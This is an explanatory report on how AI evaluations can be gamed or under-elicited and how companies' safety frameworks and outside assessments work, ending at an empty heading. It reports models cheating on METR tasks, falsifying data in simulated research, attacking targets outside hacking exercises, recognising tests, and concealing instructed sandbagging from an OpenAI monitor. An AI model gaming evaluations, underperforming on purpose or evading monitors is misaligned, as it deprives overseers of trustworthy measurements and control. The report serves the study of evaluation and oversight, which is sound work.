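A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator failed to bring it out, or that the developer or the model itself deliberately lowered the model's performance. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

Elicitation matters most for long tasks. OpenAI had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and build a working attack from them. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to build one that worked against the official release.

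The cause of a low score is not always clear. Astra scored 0% on a test of whether proteins bind to each other, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Refusals don't explain the drop, because a version of Astra without the usual refusals also scored 0%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a difference in how the two models guess, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

### High scores on public benchmarks

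Developers usually want high scores because customers and investors compare models by their results on public tests. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, rated models by having visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately there and choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

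Picking the best of many results inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the ratings differed by 17 points. If chance typically moves a rating by 10 points, the best of 27 equal versions will appear about 20 points better than it is.

The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models that anyone can download received a combined 30%. Companies can train on this data. In one experiment, doing so raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test built from arena questions.

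LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it published ratings only for models that companies released, and that the paper's simulations treated real differences between versions as luck. The reply is partly convincing, because picking the best version is ordinary product development and the effect of luck shrinks as visitors vote on the released model. But the advantage from training data doesn't shrink, and the rule about released models didn't hold for Llama 4. An experimental version tuned for conversation reached second place, while Meta's public version later ranked 32nd.

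Another weakness of public coding tests is that a model may have seen the answers during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded by using it.

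Faulty tests can also make scores too low. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find software flaws, could not reliably trace an answer to the right flaw. This capped every model's score. OpenAI added a better check and reported the problem to the test's maintainer. It also replaced a test of research questions after finding that some questions could not be answered under test conditions.

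An evaluator can correct for gaming that it can measure. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and lost 3.5 points. The older GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters and lost 5.4 points.

Developers can also revise their scores after publication. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of Astra's results after the launch and kept changing others. OpenAI says it revised the HealthBench figures because the test was misconfigured.

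### When a low score is more convenient

Developers instead have an incentive to score low when a high score brings expensive precautions or delays a release. Unlike gaming in the chemical plant example, weak testing can save money, because thoroughly eliciting a model's abilities takes staff, time and computing power. Weak testing is also hard to prove, since no evaluator can try everything. As with the ratchet effect, a developer that reveals an ability may face stricter rules later.

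Although developers may have a reason to under-test, the available evidence mostly shows haste rather than intent. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological abilities, five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. Several evaluators have adopted a standard that says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Proving intent would require something like Volkswagen's software or an internal instruction to test badly, and no such proof about an AI developer appears to be public.

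Some of OpenAI's decisions about Astra suggest the opposite. It declared that the model had reached the highest risk level in its policy for cyberattacks, which required stronger safeguards even inside the company. It also replaced two of its three tests for the most dangerous biological abilities, and set the triggers for the new ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. This gave it a chance to set triggers that were harder to reach, but Astra scored below the trigger on the old tests too, so the change didn't affect the conclusion. The old tests also had faults. In one, a variable name in the test environment revealed how many answers were correct, and some earlier versions of the model noticed.

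### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's ability in June because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). METR expresses ability as a 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of 10 hours succeeds half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person 10 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

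METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts. If a rule required strict precautions for models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, the scoring method could determine whether the rule applied.

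| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict with a 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No strict precautions |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Strict precautions |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Strict precautions |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits a rule about what a model achieves by legitimate means, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

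The verdict would be uncertain even if everyone agreed on a treatment. The interval for the lowest estimate reaches 40 hours, and the interval for the middle estimate includes it. The longest tasks take people about a day, so any figure around 40 hours is an extrapolation. METR considers none of the three results robust, so it used other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

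Under METR's usual scoring method, a model that cheats more gets a lower score. If a safety rule's trigger depended on that score, this would create an odd incentive, because the developer of a model that cheats more would be less likely to face restrictions. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could change the score without changing the model.

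### A model of incomplete tests

In AI research, "reward hacking" means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it is a structural problem that evaluators cannot remove by fixing faults one at a time. They adapt a 1991 result from economics, in which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

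In the adapted version, an AI model divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A quality is worth w to the developer, and the evaluation rewards it with weight r if it covers it. The model behaves as if a measured quality had the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w

and an unmeasured one had only (1 − λ)w. Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real goals.

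Suppose two qualities each have w = 1, and the evaluation measures only one of them, with r = 1. If λ is 0.5, the measured quality has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0.5. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the model puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality and 20% into the other. The developer gets about 5% less value than it would from an even split, which would be best.

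Wang and Huang prove that an evaluation of this kind leads to a worse result than the ideal one whenever λ is above 0. They also use the weights to predict which qualities will get too much effort. For example, if human raters reward pleasing answers more than the developer would, the model will tend to flatter its users.

The proof assumes that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. Wang and Huang treat a single overall score as the most extreme case of an incomplete evaluation, but this doesn't follow. If one score rewarded both qualities in the example at their true worth, the model would split its effort evenly. The result still matters because real tests miss some qualities.

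Wang and Huang also claim to prove that gaming gets worse without limit as models gain tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, four tools have 10 qualities and 20 tools have 210. An evaluator who can check two qualities per tool covers 80% of them with four tools but only 19% with 20.

Their assumptions imply this fall in coverage, but not the growing harm. If the example above had 100 unmeasured qualities instead of one, the loss would shrink from 5% to about 0.5%, because the model would still have only one measured quality to favour.

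Wang and Huang present two further claims as conjectures, with partial arguments and no experiments. The first is that a sufficiently capable model will begin to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that, just above that level of capability, a more capable model may leave its developer worse off. Tests of current models provide some evidence about whether a model could undermine its own evaluation, but much less about whether it would.

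### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, but a language model may learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. Evaluators look for this ability, called evaluation awareness, in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51%. Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's real behaviour, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

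OpenAI also tried a more realistic test, in which the two models continued 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of its coding tool. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer flags. The awareness Astra stated therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might. Astra tends to write shorter and less revealing reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have been aware of being tested in more than 9.6% of the tasks.

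Evaluation awareness may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they were more explicit. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, these runs are weaker evidence of what it would do on real systems.

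OpenAI tested whether Astra can hide deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, by telling Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI model checked their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

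This is strong evidence that Astra can conceal sandbagging when instructed to, but it doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own. The UK institute found no sabotage when it had Astra help with AI safety research without prompting it to misbehave. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement.

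METR had foreseen part of this difficulty in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because OpenAI could then notice. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. Better training could explain this result, but Astra may also have recognised the trap. The models' written reasoning slightly supports the training explanation. When Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would judge it, it mostly considered whether the task was meant to be impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built.

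### Remedies

Private tests made from new material make it less likely that a model is remembering the answers. After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory alone doesn't explain its lead. But outsiders can't check a private test, and a model may still recognise it as a test. New tests also quickly become too easy. Astra already solves 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts on a test built from 19 privately developed programs.

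Fine-tuning is the best-supported remedy for weak elicitation and sandbagging. The evaluator briefly trains the model on correct answers to similar tasks, then tests it again. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024) tried this on models that researchers had trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password.

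*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), led by the UK institute, tested the evaluators as well. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. Another team tried to identify the sandbagging models but couldn't do so reliably. Better prompts did not reliably recover the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration did. The same training sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove sandbagging. That uncertainty matters little for a safety trigger, because the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score.

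In both studies, people had trained the models to underperform. Sandbagging that a model develops by itself may be harder to remove, and fine-tuning needs correct answers, which are scarce for tasks that people can't yet do. A simpler problem is that refusals can lower scores. OpenAI ran its new biology tests on a version of Astra without the usual refusals, and the scores hardly changed, so refusals were evidently not keeping Astra below the trigger. On a test of how well coronaviruses enter cells, for instance, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the version without refusals scored 0.45, while the trigger was 0.75.

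A safety margin sets the trigger below the level considered dangerous, to allow for ability that the test missed. METR's result suggests how large the margin might have to be. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon were 71 hours, the usual scoring would have understated it by a factor of 6.3. To catch a similar model with a true horizon of 40 hours, the trigger would have to be about 6.4 hours. That trigger would also restrict Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, even if its score needs no correction, because according to Transformer it scores about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol under the usual scoring. The shortfall differs from one model to the next, so a single margin would not suit every model, just as a single correction would not suit every chemical plant.

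Evidence from deployment is less artificial than evidence from tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply outside the settings tested. OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks resembles real use more closely than an ordinary test does. When another AI model had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

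Monitoring after release covers real use directly, and OpenAI now runs it whenever Astra uses tools for customers. However, OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which has become less informative. Evidence from monitoring also arrives too late for a rule meant to apply before release, although it can help evaluators choose the trigger for the next model.

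## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research and METR's outside assessment

AI companies themselves write most of the rules that depend on these test scores. In a document usually called a safety framework, a developer lists the abilities it considers dangerous and the level at which each needs stronger precautions. It then tests its models, decides whether they have reached that level, and chooses how to respond. It can also rewrite the framework. Banks that calculate their own risk have less freedom, because supervisors approve their risk models and set the multiplier.

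California's SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force. A large developer must publish one and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. If it changes the framework substantially, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less, since a company can now be fined for breaking a strict promise that it was free to leave out.

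### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns AI that speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly if this happens.

Under the March 2025 version of the policy, a model crossed the highest threshold of this kind if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with better methods that get more out of the same compute. Anthropic estimated that this combined measure had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of that progress in one year would be an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. A model that crossed the threshold required at least Anthropic's ASL-4 security standard,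 which was meant to stop even governments from stealing a model.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. If it lacks adequate safeguards, Anthropic must now pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for automated research, but the dividing line in the company's public statements remained a factor of two.

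If a stricter policy required Anthropic to slow its research whenever progress reached twice the old rate, progress would fall back below the threshold and the reason for slowing down would disappear, as it did at the chemical plant where strictness lowered the count. The current policy largely avoids this problem because crossing the threshold does not by itself slow the research.

### Anthropic's own measurements

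Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

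Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report as well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

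The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it "plausible" that they had crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold. The Associated Press article *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL, quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

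In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude, its family of models, "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure could be too high if they overrate Claude's contribution. A constant bias would not explain such a steep rise, but switching to a different rating model might.

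The index also does not measure the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's own share still takes time and computing power.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to the newsletter thezvi, the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, which is compatible with the private August estimate of just below 2. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, later reported a speedup of 1.7.

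### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly six months of one person's work. METR held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and test results. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

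The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines many tests into one score, so researchers can compare models over several years even as new tests replace those that have become too easy. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

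METR combined this figure with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, although most people on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

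METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which leaves better methods, more staff and help from AI as possible causes of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work in informal polls on the company's chat system. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence,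 because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, a researcher who can prepare ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computing power to run them.

One of METR's interviewees described a more believable gain. Researchers now try some experiments that they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement.

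### Which choices change the result

Most of the gap between the published estimates comes from decisions about what to compare.

| What the estimate covers | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Only the part of the 1.9 due to AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | About 1.7 |

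The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from models that Anthropic had trained but not released. Three such models finished training between July and October. Anyone who follows only public releases sees them late or never. Anthropic's researchers may already be using them to build the next ones, so it makes sense to include them in a threshold about research inside the company.

Bot Mutiny offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The measured speedup also depends heavily on the baseline. A hypothetical company that now gains 15 points a year has sped up by a factor of 1.9 if it used to gain 8, and by 1.4 if it used to gain 11. METR lists an unusually slow period before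 October 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high.

The baseline in the March 2025 policy ended in early 2024, when METR's begins. METR's result therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed the older threshold, which also measured progress in effective compute instead of test scores. A company could make the threshold harder to reach by updating its baseline. If progress ran at 10 points a year until October 2025 and at 20 afterwards, the new pace is a twofold speedup over the old rate. But it is only 1.3 times the average for the two years up to October 2026, which is 15.

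The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it excludes uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how test difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analyst could therefore choose a defensible method to get a particular answer.

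Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends as much on the threshold's wording as on the data. If the threshold concerns total progress, a factor of 1.9 is too close to 2 to tell. If it concerns only AI's contribution, which METR guesses is 80%, the factor falls to about 1.7. Requiring the speedup to be "sustained" adds a delay, since a company that waits a year to see whether a doubling lasts will have made two years of progress in that time.

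### Cotra's reading and Anthropic's reply

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the project as her colleagues' work, compared their report with Anthropic's policy. She concluded that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed" (quoted by thezvi). METR's own review said only that a crossing in July was plausible. Her conclusion fits the central estimate for October if the threshold refers to total progress on well-specified tasks, but it is much less certain if the threshold refers to AI's contribution alone or to all of the company's research.

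Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied on the day METR published its report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised that Anthropic would publish a report in the following weeks with its own analysis, including where the company stood against the policy.

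Anthropic had conflicting interests. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome faster progress, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry in September to slow down. Nothing METR published shows that Anthropic falsified data. But the public wording in August was more reassuring than the private version, which outsiders could not have known without METR's access.

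### Revisions near a trigger

A developer that approaches a threshold can also redefine it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined one cyber threshold as a model's ability to cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. A few months later, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early alert level for that threshold. In September, it replaced the definition with a test of whether a model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

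Google said that sharper definitions would identify the threats that needed the strictest precautions. This has some merit, since a tenfold saving on an attack that defenders easily stop does little damage. But the new wording has no number, and Google made the change after one of its models came close to the old threshold. Outsiders can challenge a claim about a tenfold saving more easily than a judgement about expected harm. The revision may have made the threshold stricter or looser, depending on how Google applies it.

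In April 2025, OpenAI said it may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI reasons that strict precautions at one company achieve less once an equally dangerous system is available elsewhere.

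One careless company could loosen everyone's rules. If all developers had such a clause, strict safeguards everywhere would be an equilibrium, because no developer would have grounds to relax them. But once one company had lowered its safeguards, much weaker safeguards could also be an equilibrium. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would slow this decline, but it depends on OpenAI's own comparison of the two companies' safeguards.

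The clearest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge in its original 2023 policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued in *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also warned that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

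Critics answer that a pledge to pause matters only when the company has a lot to lose by pausing, so a company that drops the pledge as that time approaches has given the public very little. Both arguments have some force. A pause by one company might do little for safety, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it still presented the pledge as a commitment. By METR's account, Anthropic may have crossed its research threshold about five months after dropping the pledge. That timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic foresaw the crossing. Like Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker, Anthropic needs somebody else to enforce its promise.

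### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Outside evaluators are the usual remedy for a company that grades itself. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when factories neither chose nor paid them and somebody repeated their measurements. METR's arrangement with Anthropic met only some of these conditions. Anthropic invited METR, but METR relies on donations and says on its website that it takes no compensation for risk assessments. Companies do give it access and free tokens to use their models, and in this assessment it used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

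METR still needs Anthropic's permission to conduct future evaluations, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Such conflicts will probably recur, because few organisations can do these evaluations and their staff have the skills AI companies look for.

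Nobody repeated METR's measurements. Another evaluator would need the same access, and readers can't redo the analysis because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on redacted material.

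McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable concern about publishing evidence on how to speed up AI research, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator who could keep it confidential, as bank supervisors do with banks' risk models. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information.

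Anthropic's redactions matter most for METR's forecast, because readers can't judge it without the removed details. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or better methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Anthropic also decided what METR could examine. Halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap research compute depends on an auditor being able to verify that division. METR called its access unprecedented, but Anthropic could still withdraw the part most relevant to a limit on its research.

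An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto can affect what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, because they know it exists.

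### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

Amodei's September essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a company's research as it happens instead of reading a report months later, and would be harder to surprise with a redefined threshold or an unreleased model. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this programme but a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

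These remain promises by the companies, which still choose whom to admit. The value of an embedded evaluator depends partly on whether the company can end the arrangement, remove a finding or withhold a topic. An evaluator who works beside the same researchers for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Gujarat's permanent audit scheme carries the same risk. Rotating the evaluators would reduce it but lose some of their knowledge of the company.

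A law can set some of these terms. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 53, which became law instead, only requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and how much they helped assess a new model, so a company can comply by stating that it used none. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

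Requiring AI companies to hire an auditor would not be enough by itself. Gujarat's old rules required audits but let each factory choose a lenient auditor, and an AI company that could pick among competing auditors could do the same. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult while only a few organisations understand the work, but a regulator could still choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund.

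### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Accurate findings reduce risk only if they have consequences. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. Casper and his co-authors classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

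For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or access restriction, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings counted in the 86%. A developer may fix a fault quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it, or may have found the fault before the evaluator did. Neither the study nor the public can distinguish a silent repair from no repair, but companies that want credit for responding could easily name the evaluator.

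Public responses can also be impossible to check. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. The Belfer study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Such procedures could require a company to answer each serious finding within a set time and let the evaluator test the repair.

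## Proposals to limit AI progress at a measured level of capability

Anthropic's research threshold applies only to Anthropic, which can rewrite it. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers of the most advanced models agree on limits they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests basing these limits partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

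### What log-perplexity measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces the base model. Later training teaches the base model to hold conversations, reason at length and use tools.

To measure log-perplexity, a developer runs the base model on text it has not trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the score is

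−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to three tokens, the tokens contribute 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the score is the average, 1.07. A model that was always certain and right would score 0. Pachocki calls such models compressors, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space by giving likely tokens short codes.

OpenAI calculates its main score on a sample of its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the sample as a fixed snapshot that the models did not train on. The third column below converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

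| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The probabilities rise more slowly than the abilities. An average doesn't show which predictions improved, and a model may already predict brackets and familiar names almost perfectly while still improving on the few tokens that depend on the program's purpose.

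Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that log-perplexity has remained informative while ordinary tests became obsolete. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year before the model that scored 0.76 began to solve them one after another. He thinks pretraining research could change just as suddenly, as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and only partly to automation, though AI contributed to the design of the latest models.

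### What the limit would require

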